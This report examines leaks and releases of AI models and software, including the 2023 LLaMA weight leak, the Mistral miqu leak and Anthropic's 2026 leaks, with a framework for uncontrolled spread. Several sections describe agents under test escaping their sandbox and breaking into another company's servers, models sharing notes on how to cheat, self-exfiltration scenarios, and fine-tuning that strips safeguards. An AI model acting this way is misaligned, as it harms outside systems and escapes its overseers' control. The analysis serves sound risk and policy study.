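# Accidental and deliberate releases of AI systems: the cases and what they show about uncontrolled spread

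## What it means to release an AI system, and who can do it

Releasing an AI system means making it available to people outside the organisation that built it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by experts from more than 30 countries, defines model release as making a trained model available for others to use, study, modify or build into their own systems. Companies usually release models deliberately and on a schedule. Since 2022, however, models and the programs around them have also been released in ways their makers did not plan, such as when someone passed on a file meant for a few people, an engineer left a setting wrong, or a program under test got onto the internet. Private individuals have published models too, including versions they had altered to answer harmful requests.

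A maker's options after a release depend mostly on whether outsiders have a copy of the system's files or only an account on the maker's computers.

### Four things that can get out

An AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine what the model produces for a given input. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight AI, describes them as capturing what the model has learned. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop but almost nothing to copy, and anyone with a copy can run and alter it without asking its maker. A model is called open-weight when its maker lets anyone download the weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1.

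Once an AI system's weights have got out, no method exists for rolling back every copy in circulation, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Websites that host models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can delete the copies on their own pages. This is a real obstacle for casual users with bad intentions, but it doesn't affect copies on private disks or other websites. Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, explained in a passage quoted in *linkpost for jan leike on self exfiltration* that making copies and backups is very easy, while finding and securing "every last one of them" is very hard.

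Agent software is also a file, but it contains a program that lets a model act. A model by itself only turns text into more text. The software sends the model a task, reads the reply, carries out any command in it, such as running a search or some code, and feeds the result back to the model, repeating this until the task is finished. The model and software together make an agent. Once outsiders have copied the software, its maker has no better chance of retrieving it than of retrieving weights. The loss is smaller in one respect, because the software does nothing until its holder connects it to a model. The maker can set its servers to reject the leaked version, but the holder may well be able to connect it to another model.

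People who use a model on its maker's servers don't receive the model's files. They send requests over the internet, and the maker's computers run the model and return only the answers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists what the maker can still do under this arrangement: update the safety filters, monitor how people use the system, cancel a user's access, or shut the whole system down. If a stranger gets hold of an account or a key (the string of characters a program uses to identify itself to the server), the maker can cancel it once it finds out, but it can't take back the answers the stranger has already received.

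A running agent is harder to classify because different people may control its parts. The model might run on one company's servers while the agent software runs on a machine that somebody else rents. Leike's rule of thumb for whether a company controls a model is to ask whether it is "running on your servers". If it is, the company can stop an agent that depends on the model by refusing the agent's requests. If the agent uses downloaded weights on another person's machine, the company can only write to whoever runs that machine, and they may not answer. Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already done in either case, such as sending messages or copying data.

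This is one reason developers put agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program away from outside systems. It is often a virtual computer running inside a real one. *ai escaped its sandbox what does that actually mean*, an explainer for people who do not program, notes that in everyday use an agent may misread its task and delete a database, or follow malicious instructions it finds on a web page. If that happens inside the sandbox, the files on the real machine survive. During tests, the sandbox is also meant to keep the agent away from the answers and the code that marks its work.

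There are many options between keeping a model private and giving everything away. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes six levels of release: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API access (where other programs can send the model requests), downloadable, and fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) uses this scale to argue that "open or closed" is a false choice. That is a fair description of what companies do, but the step from using a model on its maker's servers to downloading it matters far more than the others for whether a release can be taken back.

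Gated access means giving weights or a service only to people whose application the maker has approved. With a service, the maker keeps control over access because it can later remove a user it has approved. With downloadable weights, it can choose only who gets the first copies, and after that it relies on those people's good behaviour.

### Accident, intention and the person who acts

A release is deliberate if the person who makes the system available intends outsiders to have it, and accidental if nobody intends that. A leak is a release the owner did not intend, whether it happened by mistake or through someone else's deliberate act. In 2023, for example, someone publicly posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model, which Meta had given only to approved applicants. Meta did not intend this release, but the person who posted the weights did.

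The LLaMA leak also shows why theft needs its own category. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. LLaMA's weights had been circulating for well over two years by then, so the finding is correct only if theft excludes passing on a file that one received with permission.

Some accidents happen without anyone leaking the system. One cause is misconfiguration, where people have left a setting wrong and the system is more open than they believe. In *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, an article for people who run school technology, Micah Miner (2026) uses misconfiguration to distinguish two of the year's best-known incidents. Agents that OpenAI was training and testing got out through a flaw in a trusted service attached to their sandbox. In Anthropic's tests, people had mistakenly left an internet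 connection open while telling the model there was none. Miner also describes a less obvious failure, in which the agent stays in the sandbox but a trusted program outside it later runs something the agent wrote.

Whether an agent's release was accidental depends on what people intended, and we can judge that without knowing what goes on inside the model. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a policy institute, stressed that nobody had specifically authorised what the agents did to real systems. A cybersecurity expert quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* blamed careless engineering and rightly cautioned that "capability is not the same thing as intent". The expert's claim that the system was "doing exactly what it was told to do" is harder to accept, because OpenAI's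 engineers had set the agents test problems and had not told them to enter another company's servers. No person meant these agents to reach outside systems, so the releases were accidental.

A company's official release is quite different from this. In August 2025 OpenAI published its first open-weight models since 2019, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the preparation. Staff retrained the larger model, as an attacker might, to see whether it could reach the level of ability that the company classes as "High" in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks. An internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that it could not. The company also found that on most of its tests some other open-weight model already scored about as well. OpenAI was assessing its own model, but outsiders have a written argument to dispute and know which company made the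 decision.

Someone who downloads a model, alters it and uploads the result doesn't have to do any of this, and neither does an employee who posts an employer's file. Both acts are releases in practice, even though the company that built the model didn't make them. Only the maker can release a model at first, but anyone with a copy can do so once the weights are out.

### Three senses of spread

"Uncontrolled spread" can mean any of three processes, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for another. No single party can stop any of the three.

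The simplest way an AI system spreads is by people copying its files. Every download can become the source of more downloads, and the developer soon loses track of the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that developers who have published a model's weights can no longer monitor how people deploy it or trace a particular misuse to its source. A takedown (a demand, usually under copyright law, that a website remove a file) makes copies harder to find but does not delete the ones people have already downloaded.

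People also build new versions, usually by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small set of new examples, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Most of this is harmless, and much of it is what publishing weights is meant to allow, such as adapting a model to a minority language or to taking medical notes. But fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reported that people had fine-tuned numerous open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to disable their protections, and that fewer than 100 examples could be enough to undo some of the defences. The result is an uncensored model, which no longer refuses harmful requests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that one person's modification can then reach many users, who don't need the skill to make it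 themselves.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix a fault for every user at once. The maker of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

Self-replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without a person doing it. Researchers have tried this in experiments. It takes considerable ability, because the system has to gain the use of a suitable machine, get the weights onto it and start them running. A weak model with none of these abilities can still spread to a million computers if people like it and copy it, so the number of copies people have made is not evidence of whether a model could copy itself.

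### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

News reports in 2026 used "escape" for nearly everything an agent did outside its test. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Oliver Sourbut (2026) complained in October that people who use such phrases loosely talk past each other, overreacting to some things and underreacting to others. He distinguishes four types of activity. He says breaking in and breaking out have already happened, and he calls full escape and insider infiltration hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

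Breaking in is gaining unauthorised access to somebody's computer system, by technical means or by trickery. Sourbut compares it with ordinary cybercrime, which he regards as largely manageable even though it costs the world trillions of dollars a year. Breaking out is an agent's escape from its own confinement. *ai escaped its sandbox what does that actually mean* offers a workable test, which is whether the agent has found a way to interact with the system that the sandbox's designers did not intend. Sourbut's running example, the 2026 incident at Hugging Face, involved both, since OpenAI's agents first got out of their sandbox and then broke into another company's servers.

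The closest thing to full escape in that explainer is "autonomous exfiltration", in which an AI copies itself onto other servers and runs there independently of the organisation it came from. Many readers take "escape" to mean this, but a sandbox escape is much more limited. A participant in *but have the weights left the server*, an online discussion of the Hugging Face incident, described the usual setup. One computer holds the weights and produces the model's replies. Another runs the agent software, which keeps track of the task and calls the model repeatedly. A third, the sandbox, executes the agent's code. An agent that gets out of the sandbox has left the machine where its code runs, but the weights are on a different and usually much better guarded one.

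That argument is based on how AI companies normally arrange their systems, and others in the discussion were not satisfied with it. They said OpenAI ought to show that no copy had left, because it had failed to notice for days that its agents were out. No one there had any evidence that a copy had left. The usual arrangement makes a full escape unlikely in such a case, but only the company's own records could rule one out.

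The discussion also raised a possibility that fits neither label well. Agent software could leave without the weights and keep using the model from outside with a stolen key. The model would stay where it was, but an agent would be running somewhere nobody had put it. In principle, the company could stop this by cancelling the key if it could identify which one was being used.

### What to ask of each case

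We can compare such different events by asking what got out, who intended the release, how long it took anyone to notice, how far the system spread, and whether its maker could recall it.

A release involves one or more of the four things above, and a headline about an "escaped model" seldom makes clear which. The LLaMA leak shows why intention has to be established separately for each person involved.

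Time until notice is hard to define because an event can start, be discovered and be publicly explained at very different times. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. OpenAI did not disclose until days later that its own models were responsible, according to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The trouble had begun well before that. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff had gone weeks that spring without noticing that models under test were sharing notes on how to cheat.

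Figures for how far an AI system has spread are usually minimums, because a download counter covers one website and misses copies shared elsewhere. Developers can put identifying patterns into a model's weights, and researchers are working on ways to tell whether one model descends from another. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists making these patterns survive modification as an open problem.

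Recall means ending everyone's use of something already released, which requires much more than getting a file taken off a website. Companies routinely do this by cancelling accounts or keys, but as far as anyone knows, it is impossible once strangers have downloaded a model's weights. If a key and weights leak in the same incident, the company can cancel the key that afternoon but has no known way to recall the weights.

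## The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights in 2023

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta argued that too few researchers had full access to large models, which was holding back work on bias, toxicity and misinformation. It offered the weights under a noncommercial licence to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. Researchers applied through a Google form, and Meta said it would decide on each application separately.

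This arrangement lasted about a week. A user called "llamanon" posted a torrent of the model on the anonymous message board 4chan, in a thread about role-playing with chatbots. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so there is no central copy to delete. The Verge Today dates the post to 3 March. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts it on the evening of Thursday 2 March, Indian time.

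Somebody then filed a request on Meta's LLaMA code page on GitHub, asking the company to add the torrent link. The requester suggested in the title that this would "save bandwidth" and included a link to Meta's application form, apparently as a joke at the company's expense.

Meta didn't deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", and that the company still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described the leak as the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

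### How the files spread

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, did much to spread the weights. He described how in an interview on 6 March and published the transcript as shawwn (2023). He began downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours. While he waited, he looked through the partly downloaded files and found a working link to Meta's own servers. Meta had sent it to the leaker, who had apparently left it in by accident. The link delivered 220 megabytes a second, fast enough to download all four models in under 20 minutes, and Presser publicized it.

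Meta shut the link off within two hours. Presser was at a party at the time, at about two in the morning. He spent 90 minutes copying the files to a commercial storage service that doesn't charge for downloads and changing his download script to fetch them from there. His announcement had more than 140,000 views by the time of the interview. He assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the models, but this was a guess, and his delight at the result may have influenced it.

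The link could also have exposed the leaker. Presser believed that Meta generated a separate link for each person it approved, so the company could identify the leaker by checking its list. Analytics India Magazine described a unique identifier code left in the leaked files, which was probably this link.

Meta began sending takedown requests within days. Clement Delangue, head of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, shared a notice about one user's copy and cautioned people against uploading the weights. In the best-documented request, on 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove Presser's page, llama-dl, saying it infringed the company's copyright. Meta's agent stated that most of the page's forks, which are copies made by other GitHub users, infringed too. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 pages in the network.

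That number is a count of pages on one website, not copies of the weights. Someone might have forked the page without downloading a model, or bypassed GitHub and used the torrent, which the takedown did not affect.

### From 130 gigabytes to four

The leaked files were of little use without a machine that could run them. A model's file size is roughly its number of parameters times the space each one takes up. Meta had stored each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so the largest model, with 65 billion parameters, took up about 130 gigabytes, and the smallest about 14. A computer has to hold the weights in memory to run the model at a useful speed, and few people had a graphics card with that much memory.

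Quantisation shrinks the file by storing each weight less precisely. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values but four bits only 16, so the program rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 steps. At half a byte each, 7 billion weights take up about 3.5 gigabytes. Real files are slightly larger because they also store a scaling factor for each small group of weights. The rounding makes the model somewhat less accurate, but it still works.

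On 10 March, a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published *llama.cpp*, a free program whose main goal was to run LLaMA on a MacBook with 4-bit weights (Gerganov, 2023). The next day, Willison (2023) reported in *Running LLaMA 7B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp* that the smallest model worked on his laptop and took up only 4 gigabytes. Soon afterwards he noted that people had seen it running, "albeit glacially slowly", on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a credit card.

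By early April llama.cpp was among the most popular projects on GitHub. Justine (2023), a volunteer on the project, announced a change that let it load LLaMA 100 times faster with half the memory. She also recalled that many people who had signed up for LLaMA had struggled to run it on their own computers. The program contained no weights, so it was equally useful to people Meta had approved and people who had used the torrent. The leak gave far more people a model to compress, though compression was possible without it.

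### Alpaca and Vicuna

LLaMA as Meta released it continued whatever text it was given, rather than working as a chatbot. Early users were unimpressed. Presser blamed the default settings in Meta's code and found the output much better after he changed them. He still advised people to treat the model as a kind of autocomplete. In the interview he predicted that some research group would turn it into something like ChatGPT within a year or two.

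On 13 March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, described a model they had made at Stanford by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 examples of instructions and good responses. In a preliminary evaluation, it behaved much like text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's commercial models. The project cost less than $600, including less than $100 for a three-hour training run on eight high-end chips.

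Vicuna followed on 30 March. LMSYS, a group of university researchers, made it by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, and said training cost around $300. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the model reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4. The group called this a "fun and non-scientific evaluation", and the result is best taken as a sign that the model was good enough to be worth using.

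These prices exclude the training that made LLaMA capable, which Meta had paid for. The $600 spent on Alpaca changed how the model responded. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's makers, told The Stanford Daily (*How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT*, 2023) that he thought much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA.

Both groups could have built their models even if nobody had posted the weights on 4chan, because university researchers were the people Meta had meant to approve. The leak had more effect on who could use the results. LMSYS published Vicuna as "delta weights", which it said in *FastChat* was a way to comply with LLaMA's licence. A delta is the difference between the new weights and the old ones, so it is useless to anyone who doesn't already have LLaMA. This formally limited Vicuna to people with Meta's permission, but anyone could download the LLaMA weights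 from a torrent.

### The senators' letter and the forecasts of harm

On 6 June 2023 two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as the senior members of a Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. A press release from Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), said the company's "vetting and safeguards appear to have been minimal". In the letter, the senators argued that Meta should have known the model would spread and appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had chosen them and what it had done to stop them passing the model on, and gave the company nine days to answer.

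Meta did reject some applicants, so the charge about vetting needs some qualification. 80 Level reported in March that many applicants, including industry researchers, had complained of being turned down for no apparent reason. But checking someone's credentials gives little indication of whether they will share a file, and approved applicants received the complete weights. The senators made a stronger point when they asked why Meta hadn't let researchers use the model on Meta's computers instead, since researchers would then have had no file to leak.

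They also put the word "leak" in quotation marks and pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. This comes close to suggesting that Meta didn't mind the leak. But Meta sent takedown requests and quickly cut off Presser's link, which suggests that at least the people handling the incident did mind.

gHacks' *Brace for impact* reproduced the best-known forecast of harm, a post by the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish. Ladish told people to prepare for large amounts of personalised spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and called open-sourcing such models a terrible idea. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had a less specific worry. He wrote in a newsletter, quoted in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, that nobody knew the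 full range of what these models could do, so each widely distributed one was another gamble.

Three months later, the senators could cite little actual misuse. Someone had used LLaMA to generate profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Their letter also cited Alpaca's public demonstration, which Stanford had taken down after it gave false and troubling answers, but that was a faulty product rather than an attack. The senators' other evidence was about what LLaMA would do if asked. It wrote a note from a supposed son asking for money, which ChatGPT had refused to write.

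That was too early to judge Ladish's forecast, and later spam figures would not settle it either. A phishing email doesn't show which model wrote it, if any did, and the senators noted that criminals had used ChatGPT for phishing despite its safeguards. A rise in phishing after March 2023 would therefore be only weak evidence that LLaMA was responsible. For the same reason, the short list of known cases is only weak evidence that LLaMA did little harm.

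The case for wider access was partly about safety too. Guzman (2023), in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*, summarised the argument that outsiders who can examine a model will find flaws and biases that its maker has missed. The senators accepted much of this, and added that closed development could entrench a few large companies. Presser argued more practically that harmful use took talent, dedication and time, which people with bad intentions tend to lack. But he conceded that a model connected to a telephone could try to swindle elderly people all day, which rather weakens his argument, since automation is a substitute for dedication.

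After the leak, LLaMA's licence restricted only the people who respected it. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a policy research centre, thought this combined the worst of open and closed release. He told CyberScoop that the model remained "relatively closed to the public at large", while any malicious actor who looked for it could get it.

### Meta's release policy since the leak

In July 2023, after the leak, Meta released Llama 2 more openly than the original model. Anyone could download it after accepting a licence, which allowed most commercial uses but required very large companies to get separate permission and listed prohibited uses in an annex. It is hard to say how much the leak influenced this decision, because Meta was already inclined towards openness, but the company had seen what a public release looked like before it chose to make one.

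People have since largely forgotten that Meta originally restricted access to the weights. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) describes Meta as launching the "open-weight Llama family" in February 2023. The weights did become openly available, but Meta had not announced an open release.

Meta became more cautious as its models improved. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI laboratory, without releasing the weights. On 5 August 2026 it launched Muse Spark 1.2, also as a closed model, but five days later it promised to publish the weights of a version of it. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, wrote that a supplier that had changed its licensing position twice in six months "has a predictability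 problem". Zuckerberg responded by giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

Meta released the promised weights on 15 October. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, more than twelve times that of the largest LLaMA. Meta says the model met the safety thresholds in its own framework. The model runs on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory. By the same calculation as in 2023, the weights would take up about 1.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so they fit only after compression.

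As of October 2026, Meta gives away very capable models but keeps its best one, Muse Wonder, to itself. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company doesn't generally open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Meta no longer relies on an application form to keep downloadable weights within a chosen group.

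Meta still objects to some of what people do with the models it has given away. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, which summarizes a Reddit post, reports that a project that publishes altered models removed its versions of Llama in May 2026 after a legal notice sent on Meta's behalf. The project also said it was setting up copies of its pages with other hosts.

### The Mistral leak of January 2024

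The French company Mistral AI had a similar leak ten months after LLaMA's and reacted far more mildly. On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users who tested it found that it performed about as well as Mistral's best open-weight model, or better, and on one test it ranked second to GPT-4. Some guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantised". Others suspected the company of leaking the model for publicity, since it had previously released models by posting torrents with little explanation.

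Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed within days that the model was the company's. In a statement carried by VentureBeat, he wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He said it was an old model, made by retraining Meta's Llama 2 so that Mistral could quickly start working with a few selected customers, and that the company had made good progress since. He added that the leaked copy was quantised and watermarked.

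If each customer's copy has a different watermark, or identifying pattern, the maker can tell whose copy leaked. Mensch didn't say whether Mistral had found the source this way. Like the identifier in the LLaMA files, a watermark can help identify who leaked a model, but it doesn't prevent the model from running.

Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution", but did not ask Hugging Face to remove the files. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the company appeared to have no plans to get the model taken down. Mistral gave no reason, but it probably had little to lose, because the model was out of date and the attention was good publicity for a company about to release better successors.

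A takedown would probably have come too late, because another user had already converted the compressed weights into a format that was easier to modify. The conversion couldn't restore the detail lost in rounding. Others built on that version. The maker of *miqu 1 103b GGUF* stacked three overlapping blocks of the model's layers to form a larger model, with about 103 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. In the credits, the maker thanks Mistral for the "original (unreleased) model", lists miqu separately as the "leaked model", and urges readers to use the company's newer official models.

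The miqu leak came from a customer's employee, and the LLaMA leak, if Presser was right about the download link, came from someone Meta had approved. Neither company had been hacked, but hackers did steal from Mistral in May 2026. They took 450 repositories of its source code and training data and threatened to publish them if they couldn't find a buyer, according to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). Mistral confirmed a breach and said its core systems and user data were unaffected.

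## Anthropic's leaks of spring 2026: documents, source code and access

Between 26 March and 21 April 2026, news outlets reported three leaks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Outsiders obtained unpublished documents, then the source code of a popular product, and then access to a model that Anthropic had decided not to release to the public. No one has reported that any model weights leaked, which is the main difference from the LLaMA leak. Anthropic could cut off the outsiders' access to the model but could not get the source code back.

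### The open document store

Anthropic runs its website through a content management system, software for storing, editing and publishing web pages. The system made uploaded files public by default, and many were never set to private. People who knew how to query the system could retrieve unpublished files without logging in. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) reports close to 3,000 such files, a count by Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge whom Fortune had asked to review the material. Roy Paz, of the security company LayerX, had found the files separately.

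The leaked files included many old banners and logos, a document about a private retreat for European chief executives at a country hotel in England, and a draft blog post announcing a model named Claude Mythos. Nolan (2026) described the draft in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*. Anthropic wrote in the draft that Mythos was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The company expected a wave of models that could exploit software flaws faster than defenders could fix them, and therefore planned to give organisations early access so they could strengthen their own code first.

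Fortune told Anthropic about the open store on Thursday 26 March, and the company closed it that day. It is unclear how long the files had been open or who else had found them. Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration", said its AI tools had played no part, and described the files as early drafts that did not involve customer data or core systems. It confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of customers.

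Closing the store stopped further downloads, but Anthropic could not make the news secret again. The practical damage was small because a blog post about a model does not let anyone run it. But the draft alerted anyone looking for unreleased models to Mythos 12 days before its announcement.

OpenAI may have had a similar but smaller exposure on 22 April. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reported that some subscribers to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had briefly seen unreleased models in its model menu, including GPT-5.5 and names such as "arcanine". The evidence is users' screenshots, and Windows Report's *GPT-5.5 Release Date Looks Set for Today* took its account from PiunikaWeb. If the screenshots are genuine, OpenAI had little to recover, because it could correct the menu and its chief executive was already hinting at a release that week.

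### The source code of Claude Code

Anthropic distributes Claude Code, its agent software for programmers, through npm, a public registry from which developers download and update programs. A company that wants to keep its source code private usually publishes a scrambled version that computers can run but people can hardly read. For debugging, developers keep a separate file, called a source map, that links the scrambled version to the original.

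At the end of March, Anthropic accidentally included this file in a routine update. The file pointed to an archive of the full source code on the company's own cloud storage, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). *Inside Claude Code*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, dates the update to 30 March and puts the source code at 1,900 files and more than 512,000 lines.

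Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain startup, found the file within hours and posted about it on X. Anthropic then withdrew the update. Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* puts the exposure at about three hours, long enough for people to copy the archive.

Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Paz thought someone had taken a shortcut around the usual release checks, which Anthropic denied (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). But an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025. Human error is a less satisfying explanation for the second leak, because a company can add an automatic check after the first.

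The code showed how Claude Code instructs the model, gives it tools and limits what it does. It also contained dozens of features that Anthropic had built but not released. One would let an assistant keep working in the background while the user was away, and another would let Claude review its last session and use what it learned in later ones. Outside developers had already worked out parts of Claude Code's design, so Axios considered the unreleased features the main new information for competitors.

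Paz was more worried about security. He said that details of Anthropic's internal systems could help sophisticated attackers get around its safeguards, but he did not describe an actual attack.

Anthropic could still block the leaked software from using Claude, but it could not stop a competitor from using the design with a different model.

### Copies, rewrites and mistaken takedowns

Programmers copied the code to GitHub within hours. *Inside Claude Code* reports more than 40,000 forks before Anthropic had the code removed, and *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, a post on the personal blog wshoffner.dev, reports over 41,500. The post also says that people stored the code on decentralised platforms that do not respond to takedown notices. As with LLaMA, the number of forks is a poor guide to how many people kept the files.

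Late on 31 March, Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act. According to Ars Technica, the notice concerned one page with the leaked code and nearly 100 named forks. GitHub disabled about 8,100 pages.

The difference arose because Anthropic had alleged in the notice that all or most of the forks infringed to the same extent as the original page. When a complainant says this about a network of more than 100 pages, GitHub applies the notice to the whole network. It had treated Meta's notice about LLaMA in much the same way. GitHub (2025) recorded a notice from Anthropic in March 2025 that reached 438 pages for this reason, so Anthropic had some warning that the statement could extend a notice to a whole network.

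This time the network included many legitimate forks of Anthropic's public page for Claude Code. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that one, belonging to a developer known as Theo, contained a small edit and no leaked code. Gergely Orosz, who writes a technology newsletter, called the takedown an abuse of the law. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that it was not intentional, and a colleague blamed "a communication mistake".

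Anthropic asked GitHub to limit the takedown to the 96 forks it had listed, according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*, and GitHub reversed the rest. Roughly 8,000 of the 8,100 pages removed were therefore not on Anthropic's list. Some of those may also have held leaked code, so probably fewer than 8,000 were removed wrongly, but the takedown clearly overreached.

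Rewrites were harder to remove than copies. The wshoffner.dev post describes versions by the programmer Sigrid Jin, who rebuilt the software instead of reposting Anthropic's files. Copyright protects the text of a program but not what the program does, so a rewrite can be legal if it doesn't follow the original too closely. There seems to be no reliable count of the rewrites.

The blog also questions whether Anthropic owns the leaked code. US copyright law requires a human author, and Anthropic has said that Claude writes much of its code. The doubt is reasonable for the parts that Claude wrote with little human direction, but weaker for a large product that people designed, selected and edited.

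The leaked version will lose value as Anthropic changes the product, but anyone who saved it can still study or adapt it.

### Outsiders using Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. In testing, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and written working programs to exploit some of them. Anthropic therefore gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) counts 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and about 40 other organisations.

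A handful of people in a private Discord channel started using Mythos the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed this two weeks later, on 21 April, after the group had shown Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* describes how the group gained access to the model. The group used automated programs to search GitHub for information about unreleased models. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access to Anthropic's systems. A data breach at Mercor, a startup that provides training data for AI, had also revealed some of Anthropic's past practices. The group combined these to guess the model's online address.

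Anthropic had restricted Mythos to a list of organisations, but each organisation and contractor had its own staff and security. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access through the approved companies, and that a leak was "bound to happen". He also concluded that China must already have got in (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). The group's success makes that more plausible but is not evidence that it happened.

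Meanwhile, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect the country's critical systems, had not received access under the restrictions, according to Tech Brew (2026), which cited Axios.

The group's source told Bloomberg that its members were interested in playing with new models, "not wreaking havoc with them", and they apparently used Mythos for simple coding tests. According to an analysis from The Verge, reproduced in TechYes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, they avoided security work partly because it might have alerted Anthropic. Most of this comes from the group itself. In a September review of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it had found no malicious activity on Mythos. That supports the group's story somewhat, but Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, and these users went unnoticed for two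 weeks.

### How the access ended

On 23 April, Fortune was still repeating Bloomberg's report that the group had access. Anthropic's August report on the risks of its models gives the best account of how the access ended. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises that part.

In April, an outsider told Anthropic that people were misusing its systems. The company found that a few contractors at data-labelling firms, whose workers write and rate answers for training, had exploited a flaw to get a key. They used it to access several models outside their assigned work. This access had been possible for several weeks and had included Mythos for about two. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the access route the same day.

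The Next Web doesn't connect this incident with the Discord group, but the two cases are very probably the same. Both involved contractors, Mythos and an outside tip in April, and the two weeks match the time between the announcement and Bloomberg's report. If they are the same, Anthropic cut off the group on or around 21 April, and Fortune's information was already out of date.

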